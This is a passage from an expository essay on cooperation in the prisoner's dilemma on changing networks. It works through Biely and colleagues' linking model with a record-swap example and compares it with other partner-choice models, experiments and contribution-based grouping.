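4. It estimates what it would earn from β new links, which it can form only if it cooperates.
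5. It adds up the payoffs it expects from cooperating and from defecting, takes the action with the higher total, and changes its links accordingly. If the totals are equal, it chooses at random.

Agents that reconsider in the same round do so simultaneously, without knowing what the others will do. An agent can cut or form a link without the other agent's consent, and the other agent cannot reject a new link until it next reconsiders. An agent that loses all its links gets one link to a randomly chosen agent, so it can start again.

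An agent can form new links only with its partners' partners. Biely and colleagues reason that a rational agent wants to avoid losses and so accepts only agents whom an existing partner recommends. They conclude that only cooperators can form new links. They call α and β the agents' "agility" because these numbers limit how quickly an agent can change its partners.

### Estimating the value of new partners

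An agent does not know what its partners' partners did in the last round, so it has to infer what they would be worth. It takes one partner's total payoff, subtracts the part that came from partners the two have in common, and divides the rest by the number of partners they don't have in common. This gives an average payoff per unfamiliar partner, which the agent multiplies by β:

G = β × (partner's total payoff − payoff from shared partners) / (number of partners not shared).

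Suppose a collector and one of their partners both send, and the partner swaps with ten people. Two of the ten also swap with the collector, and both sent last month. Of the other eight, six sent and two kept. The partner's total was 8 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 22, including 6 from the two shared partners. The collector sees the 22, subtracts the 6, and divides the remaining 16 by eight to get 2 per link. With β = 6, the estimated gain G is 12.

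A better-informed collector would link to the six senders and expect 18. Biely and colleagues call their version the "rational worst case scenario" because agents who knew who the cooperators were would have more to gain from new links. That label is correct as long as the partner cooperated. A partner who defected earned 4 from each cooperator and 0 from each defector, which is 1 more per link than a cooperator would have earned from the same people. The formula would then overstate the value of a randomly chosen new partner.

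### When cooperating pays more

Let n be the number of links an agent still has after cutting, m of them to cooperators. As on a fixed network, these links pay a total of 4m − n if the agent cooperates and 4m if it defects. The total temptation to defect is therefore n, or 1 per link. Here cooperating also brings in G, the expected gain from new links, so an agent should cooperate if G is greater than n.

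If everybody nearby cooperates, each new link is worth 3, and with β = 6 the gain G is 18. The table shows the totals for agents with different numbers of links.

| Existing links | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 18 = 21 | 4 |
| 10 | 30 + 18 = 48 | 40 |
| 18 | 54 + 18 = 72 | 72 |
| 20 | 60 + 18 = 78 | 80 |

An agent with 10 links cooperates and one with 20 defects, although both face the same payoffs and have equally reliable partners. An agent can add six links however many it already has, while the gain from defecting grows with each existing link. At 18 links, the gain from defecting equals the gain from adding links. For other payoffs the threshold is βR/(T − R), where β is the number of links the agent can add. In the swap, this is 3β.

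An agent can have more links than the bound, but it will then defect. For example, an agent with 17 links cooperates and forms six more. With 23 links, if its partners all cooperate, it expects 69 + 18 = 87 from cooperating and 92 from defecting, so it defects at the next opportunity. The bound is lower where some potential partners defect. The collector in the earlier example, who put G at 12, would send with 11 partners and keep with 13.

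Premise 4 is false for these agents because the number of games they play in the coming round depends on whether they cooperate. The other four premises hold in their own calculations. They consider only their own payoffs in the next round, they treat each partner's action as given, and they cannot change the payoffs on a link. The result depends heavily on reserving new links for cooperators. If defectors could also add six cooperating partners, they would expect another 24, and defecting would have the higher expected payoff at any number of links.

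Biely and colleagues describe two sanctions against defectors. Partners cut their links to them, and they cannot form new ones. When deciding whether to defect, an agent considers only the second sanction. It expects its partners to keep cooperating with it and does not foresee that they will leave. Their departure affects its later decisions, however, because with fewer links it has less to gain by defecting.

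In the conference abstract *Emerging cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on dynamic networks*, Biely, Dragosits and Thurner (2006) stress the contrast with networks whose links cannot change. They write that when links can change, cooperating can be more profitable than defecting, "thus resolving the dilemma". The table supports this for an agent with few links and cooperative surroundings, but whether such agents remain common depends on what happens when many of them decide at once.

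### Simulations

Biely and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, usually for 100,000 rounds. At the start, any two agents had a 1% chance of being linked, so each had about ten partners. The starting network did not affect the later results.

When all agents reconsidered in every round (p_u = 1), with α = β = 6, cooperation rose and fell in a regular cycle. The number of cooperators could change by about half the population within three rounds. The average number of links swung between about 4 and 13, and at the low points up to 10% of the agents had lost all their links.

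A simplified example shows why. Suppose that every agent has 10 partners and everyone cooperated in the last round. Each expects 48 from cooperating and 40 from defecting, so they all cooperate and form six links each. Each new link adds a partner for both agents, so the average number of partners rises to about 22. Each agent now expects 66 + 18 = 84 from cooperating and 88 from defecting. They all defect, and each earns 0 instead of the 88 it expected. Agents then cut the links that no longer benefit them, until they have so few that they would gain little by defecting and cooperation can begin again. The agents in the simulations differed from one another, so the swings were less extreme.

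The forecast that partners will repeat their last action is badly wrong here because they are all making the same calculation. It becomes more accurate when fewer agents reconsider at once. If each agent reconsiders with probability p_u = 0.1, a partner has at least a 90% chance of repeating its action. At p_u = 0.5, the number of cooperators stayed within a range of about 12% of the population, the average number of links stayed between 5.4 and 6.5, and only 1% of the agents lost all their links in a given round. Below 0.5, the fluctuations became more irregular but not much smaller.

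With α = β = 6, the share of cooperators ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Roca and colleagues' simulations showed that the share ends up at zero when maximisers are on a fixed network, so being able to change links makes a large difference. Average cooperation was highest when p_u was about 0.6, or about 0.7 with α = β = 4. Biely and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. The oscillations undermine cooperation when agents' decisions are too synchronised, and randomness breaks up cooperative structures when the decisions are too independent. Average payoffs were also higher at p_u = 0.6 than at 0.1, because more agents had very high payoffs, although the most common payoff was lower.

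Slow updating allowed agents to keep more links. For p_u = 0.1, Biely and colleagues estimate that agents defect once they have more than about 13 links. This limit is lower than 18 because some potential partners defect. The agents had about 12 links on average, and Biely and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that the agents had arranged themselves efficiently. Their estimate values a new link at R times the share of cooperators, so a limit of 13 implies that about 72% of the agents cooperated. But it leaves out the loss of 1 on each new link to a defector. Including that loss lowers the limit to about 11, so the average agent was close to the point where defecting gives a higher payoff, and may have been past it.

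Agility also affects cooperation. Biely and colleagues raised α and β together from 1 to 7, with p_u at 0.5. When both were 1, most agents defected, and agents had about 1.3 links each. The decision rule suggests why. With β = 1, the bound is three links even if everyone nearby cooperates, and a cooperator with several defecting partners can drop only one of them at a time. At higher values most agents cooperated, but the improvement levelled off once cooperators could cut nearly all their links to defectors.

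The outcome is most sensitive to P, the payoff from mutual defection. In the swap P is 0, the same as the payoff from having no link, so two defectors gain nothing from staying together and cut the link. When Biely and colleagues raised P above 0, defectors kept their links to each other and cooperation collapsed almost entirely. Adding 1 to all four payoffs would not affect the original argument for defection, because defection would still be dominant and the gain from defecting would be the same. But in this model two linked defectors would then earn 1 each and have no reason to separate. The model therefore fits a real dilemma only if people do at least as well without a partner as they do under mutual defection. Two firms that cheat each other a little but still profit from trading do not fit.

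When R and T rose together, so that the temptation stayed at 1, new links became more valuable but players gained no more than before by defecting on existing ones. Cooperation increased until it levelled off. The update probability made more difference when R was low.

### Other models with changing links

*Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (2007), a review of networks whose links change along with their members' behaviour, notes that all the papers it cites on the prisoner's dilemma report increased cooperation. Players' payoffs depend on their surroundings, which they can improve on such a network, for instance by cutting links to defectors.

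In much of this work, players copy their successful neighbours. *Evolutionary games on graphs* treats the model by Biely and colleagues as fundamentally different, because its agents estimate their upcoming payoffs and the total number of links can rise and fall. In a model by Zimmermann and Eguíluz, the number of links stays fixed, and dissatisfied defectors replace defecting partners with new ones. Cooperation reaches high levels, and the best-connected players are mostly cooperators. Maximisers would find it hardest to keep cooperating in that position, since each additional link adds 1 to the temptation to defect.

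Jorge Pacheco and colleagues studied the case where links form and break much faster than players change their actions. The effective payoff from each kind of partner is then the ordinary payoff times the fraction of time such links exist. Suppose two senders are linked 90% of the time, and a sender and a keeper 60% of the time. With the payoffs of the swap, a sender gets 2.7 from another sender and −0.6 from a keeper, while a keeper gets 2.4 from a sender and still 0 from another keeper. Sending is now better among senders, though keeping is still better among keepers, as in a stag hunt.

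In that example, senders do better because their links to one another last longer. In the model by Biely and colleagues, the advantage comes only from the links an agent is about to form, and it disappears once the agent has enough links.

### New links at random

The published version of the model includes a variant in which new links lead to randomly chosen agents instead of partners of partners. An agent still weighs the gain from new links against the number it already has, but that gain now depends on the share f of all agents who cooperate. A random new link is worth 3f − (1 − f) = 4f − 1 to a cooperator on average, and six are worth 24f − 6.

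| Share of cooperators | Average value of six random links | Cooperating pays more with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 18 | fewer than 18 links |
| 0.9 | 15.6 | up to 15 links |
| 0.7 | 10.8 | up to 10 links |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | up to 3 links |
| 0.25 | 0 | none |

Agents therefore have an incentive to cooperate even when they do not find new partners through old ones. But this incentive weakens quickly as cooperation declines, and with random links an agent in a cooperative neighbourhood is not protected from a decline elsewhere. An agent that looks for partners among its partners' partners is choosing from agents that one of its partners could have dropped but has not.

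The rule for choosing new partners also affects the shape of the network. In the original version, two partners of the same agent were much more likely to be linked to each other than in a random network with the same number of links. Biely and colleagues found this unsurprising because a link to a partner's partner always completes a triangle. Randomly chosen links would rarely complete one in a population of 1,000. This clustering was weaker around agents with many links, a pattern network researchers call hierarchical.

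### The comparison with phone calls

Biely and colleagues also examined how the number of links varied between agents. In some networks, called scale-free, the share of members with k links is roughly proportional to k^−γ when k is large. This is a power law with exponent γ, and it appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The larger γ is, the faster the share falls as k increases. In the published version, the model's exponent is 8.6, which Biely and colleagues present as a match for the 8.4 that other researchers had found in a network of mobile phone calls.

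The phone figure comes from Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, who analysed 18 weeks of calls by about a fifth of one country's population. They linked two users if each had called the other at least once, which gave 4.6 million users and 7.0 million links. The curve they fitted is not a simple power law, however. It is proportional to (k + 10.9)^−8.4, and the added 10.9 makes it much flatter at ordinary numbers of contacts. Its slope at k contacts corresponds to an exponent of 8.4k/(k + 10.9):

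| Number of contacts | Exponent that matches the slope there |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 6.9 |
| 144 | 7.8 |

Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues report in *Analysis of a large-scale weighted network of one-to-one human communication* that no user in this network had more than 144 contacts, so the slope never reaches 8.4 within the data. Biely and colleagues fitted the tail of their distribution with k^−γ and no added constant, so the two exponents describe different curves. A power law with an exponent of 8.6 falls more steeply than the phone curve at every number of contacts in the data. Phone users also had fewer connections than the agents, with an average of three contacts compared with about six links per agent at p_u = 0.5 and twelve at p_u = 0.1.

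Other phone networks and other definitions of a contact give very different results, so there is a wide range of exponents that a model could match. When Onnela and colleagues included one-way calls, the average rose to 6.3 contacts and the maximum to 34,625, which cannot be one person's social circle. They cite an exponent of 2.1 for incoming calls on landlines. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) lists an exponent of 5 for 2.5 million customers of a Belgian mobile company, and 2.9 and 1.7 for incoming and outgoing calls in another telephone network. *A comparative analysis of the statistical properties of large mobile phone calling* (2014) fits power laws with an exponential cut-off, which imply fewer people with very many contacts than a pure power law does. Blondel, Decuyper and Krings say in *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis*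 (2015) that the distributions have a similar general form, but that their exact shape depends on the data, the definition of a link and the length of the period covered.

The network's degree distribution also depends on p_u. At p_u = 0.6 its tail looked like a power law, but at p_u = 0.1 Biely and colleagues found that the network was "certainly not scale-free", and at p_u = 1 the distribution changed during each cycle. These results are hard to reconcile with Thurner's claim that the networks are scale-free "over wide parameter regions".

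A power law this steep is also difficult to establish from a simulation of this size. With an exponent of 8.6, agents with twice as many links are nearly 400 times as rare, and those with ten times as many are about 400 million times as rare. Even after averaging over many networks, the tail can cover only a narrow range of k, where many curves look straight on logarithmic axes. According to *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, fitting a straight line to such a plot can be grossly inaccurate and tends to give biased exponents. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) applied statistical tests to nearly 1,000 real networks and found no evidence of scale-free structure, direct or indirect, in 43% of them.

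Even an exact match would be weak evidence that people choose partners as these agents do, because different processes can produce the same distribution. Onnela and colleagues suggest that the steep decline in their data has causes other than cooperation. The mobile data exclude institutional numbers, which account for most of the very well-connected landlines, and a mobile call normally reaches one person at a time, unlike an email. A more direct test would examine whether people stop cooperating as they gain partners, as the decision rule predicts. Call records cannot be used for this test because they do not show who cooperated.

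## Whether the linking model avoids repetition and reputation

The model by Biely and colleagues only partly avoids repetition and reputation. Each agent ignores everything after the next round and has no record to protect, and it cooperates when doing so brings in enough new partners. But the agents play repeatedly, use others' past actions to predict their next ones, and follow a rule under which only cooperators can add links.

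### Who may add links

The rule about new links provides the whole incentive to cooperate. If an agent with 10 cooperative partners could add six more and still defect, it would expect a payoff of 16 × 4 = 64, compared with 48 from cooperating.

The rule does not have to keep out every defector, however. Suppose that a defector who tries to add six cooperative partners succeeds with each of them with probability x. With n existing links to cooperators, defecting is worth 4n + 24x and cooperating is worth 3n + 18, so cooperating is better if

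x < (18 − n)/24.

| Existing links | Cooperating pays more if x is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0 |

An agent with few partners has a reason to cooperate even if defectors find new partners more than half the time, but an agent with many partners has such a reason only if defectors almost never find new ones.

Biely and colleagues defend the rule by saying that rational agents accept only recommended partners. But agents in the simulations cannot refuse a new link, so the modellers, not the agents, keep defectors out. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2017) studies a model that gives cooperators a similar privilege. A cooperator can replace a defecting partner with a random player, but the defector cannot do the same.

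To justify such a rule, we have to explain why agents would refuse defectors and how they would recognise them. A cooperator has a reason to refuse, since a link to a defector lowers its payoff by 1. Recognising a defector is harder, because it requires predicting how the other agent will act in the coming round.

### Recommendations and reputation

A shared partner can report only what an agent did in earlier rounds, so a recommendation is a form of reputation.

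It also doesn't match the rule in the model. Suppose one collector kept every record last month but has decided to send this month, while another sent last month and now intends to keep. In the model, the first can add partners and the second can't. A shared partner who goes by last month's conduct would recommend the second and warn against the first.

If recommendations decided who could add links, a one-period maximiser would have no reason to send. A collector with ten partners and a good record could add six more whatever they did this month, and would expect 64 from keeping and 48 from sending. With a bad record, the same collector could add nobody and would expect 40 from keeping and 30 from sending. Sending would bring in new partners only next month, as it does in models of indirect reciprocity.

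Another problem is that recommendations require people to pass on accurate information about one another, which is itself a form of cooperation. Chavalarias gives this as a reason for leaving reputation out of a model of partner choice in *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks*. In the linking model, an agent's payoff depends only on its own links, so it gains nothing by recommending one partner to another. If making a recommendation took even a little effort, a one-period maximiser wouldn't make one.

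The agents also use information about the past to estimate the value of new links. They base the estimate on a current partner's earnings or, in the variant with random links, on the strangers' own actions. But an agent's own record doesn't affect what it can gain. Its reason to cooperate is that the model ties new links to its present action. Biely and colleagues can therefore claim to do without reputation as an incentive, but only if they give up recommendations as the explanation of their rule.

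### Earlier and later rounds

Agents in the linking model ignore later rounds when they decide, so learning that the coming round was the last would not change their choices. By contrast, two collectors who follow grim trigger would both defect if they learned this.

Earlier rounds matter more, because they determine which links an agent starts with and because the agent assumes that its partners will do what they did last time. In *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks*, Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007) make the same assumption about how players choose their links, but they write that players "naively believe" a partner will go on acting in the same way, whereas Biely and colleagues present their agents as perfectly rational.

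This belief is badly wrong when all the agents reconsider at once, as the cycles in the simulations show. But an agent that is wrong about its existing partners isn't necessarily mistaken to defect, because defecting yields more on those links whatever the partners do. The belief affects an agent's choice only through which links the agent cuts and how much it values new ones.

The agents also fail to foresee that others will link to them, and this can change their decision. Suppose everyone has 10 partners and cooperates, and each agent adds six links. Each also receives about six links from others, and would receive them even if it defected, because the others choose partners based on the last round. An agent that ignores these incoming links expects 48 from cooperating and 40 from defecting. An agent that counts them expects 66 and 64, so it still cooperates, but by a margin of 2 instead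 of 8. With 13 partners, it would expect 75 and 76, and would defect. If everyone else cooperates and each agent adds six links, an agent that ignores incoming links cooperates when it has at most 17 partners, and one that counts them cooperates when it has at most 11.

In Biely and colleagues' defence, both problems are much smaller when agents reconsider at different times. If only one in ten reconsiders each round, an agent can expect at most 0.6 incoming links per round on average, so ignoring them is a sensible approximation. When everyone reconsiders together, agents make the same mistake in every cycle, so "perfect rationality" overstates how rational they are.

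### A one-period linking game

We can remove earlier rounds by letting the collectors meet only once. Suppose eleven collectors meet who have no existing partners and know nothing about one another's past.

1. Each privately tells an organiser whether they will send or keep. The choice is binding and applies to all of that collector's swaps.
2. The organiser announces everybody's choice.
3. Any two collectors can become partners if both agree. We assume that they do so whenever both would gain.
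4. The swaps take place, and the collectors never meet again.

A sender refuses to link with a keeper, because the sender would lose 1. Two senders accept each other and earn 3 each. If all N collectors send, each earns 3(N − 1), which is 30 here. If one collector kept instead, every sender would refuse to swap with that collector, who would earn 0. Universal cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone is a one-period maximiser and nobody has a reputation.

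| Other collectors who send | Send | Keep | Be accepted as a sender, then keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone keeping is also an equilibrium, but a weak one. A collector who was the only one to send could refuse everybody and still get 0, so switching to sending wouldn't change their payoff. If there is any chance that someone else will send, sending has the higher expected payoff. Sending is therefore never worse than keeping, as was also true when a courier let the collectors cancel their swap.

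The last column shows why the choice has to be binding. If collectors could change their minds after finding partners, someone with ten partners would gain 10 by keeping all the records. Every maximiser would do this, so each link would be worth 0 and the others would learn nothing from an announcement. The same happens if collectors choose their partners before the organiser reveals who is sending.

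Small failures of enforcement do less harm. Suppose each collector who has chosen to send has a 0.1 probability of being able to back out after the links have formed, in which case they will keep their records. The expected value of a link between two such collectors is 0.9 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.7 for each, so they still want to form it. They also still refuse anyone who openly chose to keep.

In this game, only premise 4 is false. The payoffs on each link are the usual ones, the collectors care only about their own payoff in the single round, and no one's decision to send depends on anyone else's. A collector's choice affects only how many partners they get. Collectors announce this choice before they link, but it doesn't act as a reputation, because it is the action that determines the payoffs and nobody has to use it to predict a later one.

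The one-period game supports one reading of the linking model, in which agents commit to an action for the coming round and others see it before accepting links. On that reading, it makes sense that only cooperators can add partners. But agents in the model also have existing links, and those partners cannot leave before the round is over, so agents defect once they have enough links. In the one-period game, cooperating is the better choice however many collectors there are.

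### Models in which players copy others

Other models in which players choose their partners also produce cooperation, but in many of them players copy one another. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) give cooperators and defectors the same right to change partners. A player dissatisfied with a defecting partner may redirect the link to one of that partner's other neighbours. If only one of the two wants to change the link, that player's chance of success depends on how their total payoffs compare. Players also occasionally revise their strategies, and the revision process favours strategies with higher payoffs.

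The outcome depends on W, which measures how quickly players adjust their links compared with their strategies. Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 players with an average of 30 links each and payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Defectors took over at low values of W, but cooperators eliminated them when W was above about 4. The benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, whereas an earlier rule for fixed networks required a benefit more than 30 times the cost.

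Defectors can change partners as freely as anyone else in this model, but they do badly because their partners keep trying to leave them, while nobody tries to leave a cooperator. With these payoffs, however, a player with 30 partners would still earn 30 more by defecting in the coming round, because the partners leave only afterwards. A one-period maximiser would therefore defect. Cooperation wins in the model because successful strategies spread over many rounds. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) extends this approach by letting the speed at which players adjust their links evolve as well, which leads to an arms race between cooperators and defectors.

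Players in the model by Hanaki and colleagues choose their links by comparing costs and benefits for the next round, much as Biely and colleagues' agents do. They can end a link alone but need the other player's consent to form one. They choose their actions separately, by copying whoever got the highest payoff among their neighbours and themselves. High levels of cooperation can arise even in large populations, as long as each player has few links.

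This difference in how players choose their actions may explain why the two models respond differently to similar conditions. Hanaki and colleagues set the payoffs so that defectors can profitably stay linked to one another, a condition under which cooperation collapses in the linking model. They also find more cooperation when links are costly and players seldom meet the partners of their partners. Clusters of mutual partners protect existing cooperation but hinder its spread. Biely and colleagues likewise find that cooperation does not depend on meeting partners of partners, since average cooperation was slightly higher when new links were random.

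*Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2007) develops the work of Zimmermann and Eguíluz on copying in changing networks. Some players become "leaders", who have high payoffs and whom many others imitate. The leaders keep the population stable and highly cooperative, but a disruption to them can spread through the whole network. If players worked out their own best response instead, the population would depend much less on its leaders, but players would have no reason to copy a leader's cooperation.

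In *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*, Chavalarias describes a mechanism closer to the linking model's. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before responding. Players keep an "address book" of people who have cooperated with them and often choose their next partner from it. Unconditional cooperators end up in many address books, so they play more games than anyone else and can do well even though selfish players exploit them. As in the linking model, cooperators gain by playing more often. But in Chavalarias's model they have to cooperate first and wait for others to come back to them, and a one-period maximiser would place no value on those later games.

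### Models with a future to protect

Cooperation can also come from players who maximise their payoff over a whole lifetime rather than one period, as in *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica, 2013). Each player survives to the next period with probability δ, can propose a fixed number of links to random strangers, and receives links that others propose. Players know nothing about a new partner's past, so a defector can lose only existing partners.

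Suppose everyone else cooperates for life, and take a player who can propose one link at a time. In the postal swap, a cooperator earns 3 per period from the proposed link and another 3, on average, from links that others have proposed. A defector loses every partner after each period. The defector can replace the proposed link at once, but cooperators are looking for new partners only if an old one has died or they have died themselves and a newcomer has taken their place. A link survives with probability δ², so the defector receives only 1 − δ² new links per period. Defecting is worth 4 + 4(1 − δ²), and cooperating is at least as good if

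6 ≥ 8 − 4δ², or δ ≥ 0.71.

The threshold is much higher than the 0.25 for two collectors who follow grim trigger, because a defector can partly make up for lost partners by finding new ones. A player with δ = 0 gets 6 from cooperating and 8 from defecting, so defecting is better.

Even very patient players cannot sustain universal cooperation if T is more than twice R and P is 0. Cooperators and defectors may then coexist. With T at 2.25 times R and S at minus half of R, the formula from Lucier and colleagues implies that about 86% of very patient players cooperate. In other cases, cooperators have to turn down some proposed links at random. They lose some good partners this way, but defecting becomes even less profitable. Universal defection is also always an equilibrium.

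In *Social Games*, Jackson and Watts (2005) analyse both one period and several. In one period, they require that each group of partners play a Nash equilibrium of their game and that no group of players could leave their partners and all do better in another such equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so choosing partners doesn't produce cooperation. This result is compatible with the one-period linking game because players in Jackson and Watts's model don't commit to an action before they match.

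With two periods, the threat of finding a new partner can change what people do. Jackson and Watts give an example in which one player can choose between two possible partners. In the first period, the chosen partner earns 10 by cooperating and 11 by taking advantage of the player who chose them. A partner who takes advantage loses their place to the rival and misses a payoff of 2 in the second period. The threat works if the partner gives that period a weight of at least one half. It would have no effect in the last round of the postal swap, where a collector gets 0 either by having no partner or by swapping with another defector.

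*Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (Abián, Bernad and colleagues, 2026) follows groups of 30 to 200 agents for 300 rounds. Each agent has a fixed willingness to cooperate with strangers, which it combines with its memory of how a particular partner has treated it. Agents don't copy others or maximise payoffs. They also differ in how many partners they want, and those with more than they want tend to drop the partners who have defected most often. There is no gossip or public record.

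Whether more cooperative agents earn higher payoffs depends on how much agents respond to past treatment. In groups of 100 with a balanced mix of dispositions, the rank correlation between willingness to cooperate and total payoff was 0.72 when agents gave most weight to a partner's past behaviour and −0.75 when they mostly followed their own dispositions. When they weighted the two equally, it took about 43 rounds on average before the more cooperative agents were doing better. This model can do without public reputation only because partners meet repeatedly. A player who considered only the first round would have no reason to cooperate.

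### Experiments with changing networks

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports that in earlier experiments, fixed networks did little or nothing to promote cooperation, but people maintained cooperation when they could change their partners. Lucier and colleagues also mention evidence from an online game, where cheaters lost partners at a higher rate than others.

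It is less clear how quickly links should change. In the *Quality versus quantity* experiment, with 1,529 participants in 90 networks, cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. One plausible reason is that people cannot get away from defectors if links change too slowly, while defectors can soon find new victims if links change too quickly. In other web-based experiments, even slow changes raised cooperation substantially, and faster changes raised it further but by less. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, describe a similar division in the wider literature. Some studies suggest that cooperation emerges above a threshold rate, as Santos and colleagues found, and others suggest a "Goldilocks zone" of intermediate rates.

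People also do not necessarily punish defectors by leaving them. In the web-based experiments with standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperators mostly avoided forming links with defectors but seldom cut existing ones. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, cooperators did cut those links, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. Agents in the linking model drop unprofitable partners as soon as they can, so the model may overstate how readily people drop defectors under standard payoffs.

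Researchers also disagree about whether changing links helps by itself or because people know one another's records. *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* reports that theoretical studies have found both reputation information and the ability to change links quickly to be important. David Melamed and colleagues tried to separate the two in an experiment. They assigned each of 1,979 people recruited online to one of 16 versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to Northwestern University's summary, *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*. Cooperation was high in changing networks even when participants knew nothing about others' reputations.

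This supports the view that cooperation in changing networks doesn't require public records. However, Melamed and colleagues also found equally high cooperation on fixed networks when participants could choose a separate action for each partner. In many network experiments, people have to treat all their partners alike, so they cannot punish a defector without also hurting their other partners. Either cutting the link to the defector or defecting against that partner alone solves this problem. Part of the benefit of changing networks may therefore come from letting people reciprocate with each partner individually, which again depends on repeated contact.

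None of this settles whether a one-period maximiser would cooperate. Withholding information about strangers does not stop participants from caring about their current partners' future behaviour. A participant may send this round to keep a partner for the next five, which looks the same as sending to attract more partners now. Participants may also cooperate because they care about others or dislike breaking a norm.

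A direct test would have strangers play a single paid round. In one group, participants would make binding choices and see everyone else's before agreeing to any links. In another, they could change their choices after linking. One-period maximisers should cooperate in the first group, provided they think somebody else might, and defect in the second. Some people would probably cooperate in either group, so the relevant result would be the difference in cooperation rates.

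## Matching players by what they contribute

In the linking model, sending a record brings a collector more partners. Sending could also bring a better partner if somebody paired the collectors after they had chosen, matching senders with senders. Each collector would still play only one game, with the usual payoffs, but a one-period maximiser might then have a reason to send.

### Four collectors in ranked pairs

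Suppose four collectors who will never meet again each hand an organiser a box that either contains a record or is empty, without knowing what the others are handing over. The organiser ranks those who gave a record above those who kept theirs, breaks ties at random, and pairs the top two together and the bottom two together. Each collector then receives their partner's box. The collectors know these rules in advance and cannot refuse their partner.

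If three collectors send, the keeper ends up in the bottom pair with one of them and earns 4. Each sender has a one in three chance of being that partner, and so expects (3 + 3 − 1)/3 = 5/3. The other cases work in the same way:

| Number who send | Each sender expects | Each keeper expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5/3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | – |

Three senders and one keeper form a Nash equilibrium. A sender who switched to keeping the record would land in the bottom pair with the other keeper and get 0 instead of 5/3. The keeper would get 3 instead of 4 by sending.

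Universal sending is not an equilibrium. If everyone else sends, a collector who keeps drops to the bottom pair but still has a sender as a partner, so keeping yields 4 instead of 3. In the one-period linking game, universal sending was an equilibrium because senders could refuse a keeper. Universal keeping is an equilibrium here too, because a lone sender gets −1. With one or two senders, at least one collector gains by switching.

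Only premise 4 is false. The collectors choose simultaneously, so nobody's action depends on anyone else's, and the payoffs within a pair are the same as in the postal swap. A collector's choice affects only which other collector they meet.

The equilibrium doesn't tell the collectors which of them should keep. Suppose a collector thinks that each of the others will send with probability p, independently. Sending is worth 5/3 more than keeping if one or two of them send, which has a probability of 3p(1 − p). Otherwise it is worth 1 less. On average, sending is therefore better by

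8p(1 − p) − 1,

which is positive if p is between about 0.15 and 0.85. So a one-period maximiser who is very unsure about the others should send, and should keep only if fairly confident that they will nearly all do the same thing. If everyone sends with a probability of about 0.85, nobody gains by changing, and each expects about 2.56.

### Larger groups

Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues (2010) developed the general version in *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping*. Each of N players has an endowment w and decides how much of it to put into a group account. The organiser ranks the players by contribution, breaking ties at random, and divides them in that order into groups of n. Each token in a group's account pays m tokens to every member of that group, including the person who contributed it.

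If m is between 1/n and 1, the group gains from each unit contributed, but the contributor loses 1 − m on it. If groups were formed at random, contributing nothing would therefore be a dominant strategy. The example of the four collectors is the case with N = 4, n = 2, w = 5 and m = 0.8, except that each collector must contribute all or nothing and every payoff is 5 lower.

Contributing nothing is always an equilibrium. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues prove that a second kind of equilibrium exists if

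m ≥ (N − n + 1)/(Nn − n² + 1).

In this equilibrium, z players contribute nothing and the rest contribute everything. The number of free riders z is a whole number between L and L + 1, where

L = N(1 − m)/(mN − mn + 1 − m).

For the four collectors, m must be at least 0.6, which means a parcel must be worth at least 1.5 times what it costs to send. L is 0.44, so there is one free rider. With twelve collectors in pairs, a parcel must be worth only 1.1 times its cost. With just two collectors, the organiser has nobody to sort, so the incentive to send disappears.

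Some free riders remain in equilibrium. If everyone contributed the same positive amount, any player could contribute nothing and still share a group with contributors. The top contributors also cannot exactly fill one or more groups, because each could then give slightly less without dropping into a lower group. So some top contributors must risk landing in a mixed group with people who give less. If they had anything left to contribute, each would add a little to avoid that risk, so in equilibrium they contribute everything.

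The lower contributors must give nothing. Otherwise, one of them could gain by giving either slightly less without changing groups or slightly more to secure a place in the mixed group. There must also be too few of them to fill a group, since members of a group made up only of free riders would have a reason to contribute a little and move up.

The number of free riders does not rise as more groups join. With m = 0.5 and groups of four, for example, two people free-ride whether the population is 12 or 120. Total contributions therefore come close to the maximum in a large population but never reach it.

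### An experiment with 80 rounds

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues tested the mechanism on 96 undergraduates at George Mason University. In each of eight sessions, 12 subjects played 80 rounds in groups of four, with 100 tokens to divide in every round. A computer formed new groups each round using only that round's contributions. The value of m was 0.5 in half the sessions and 0.3 in the other half.

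| | m = 0.5, predicted | m = 0.5, observed | m = 0.3, predicted | m = 0.3, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution out of 100 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 75 | 70.1 |
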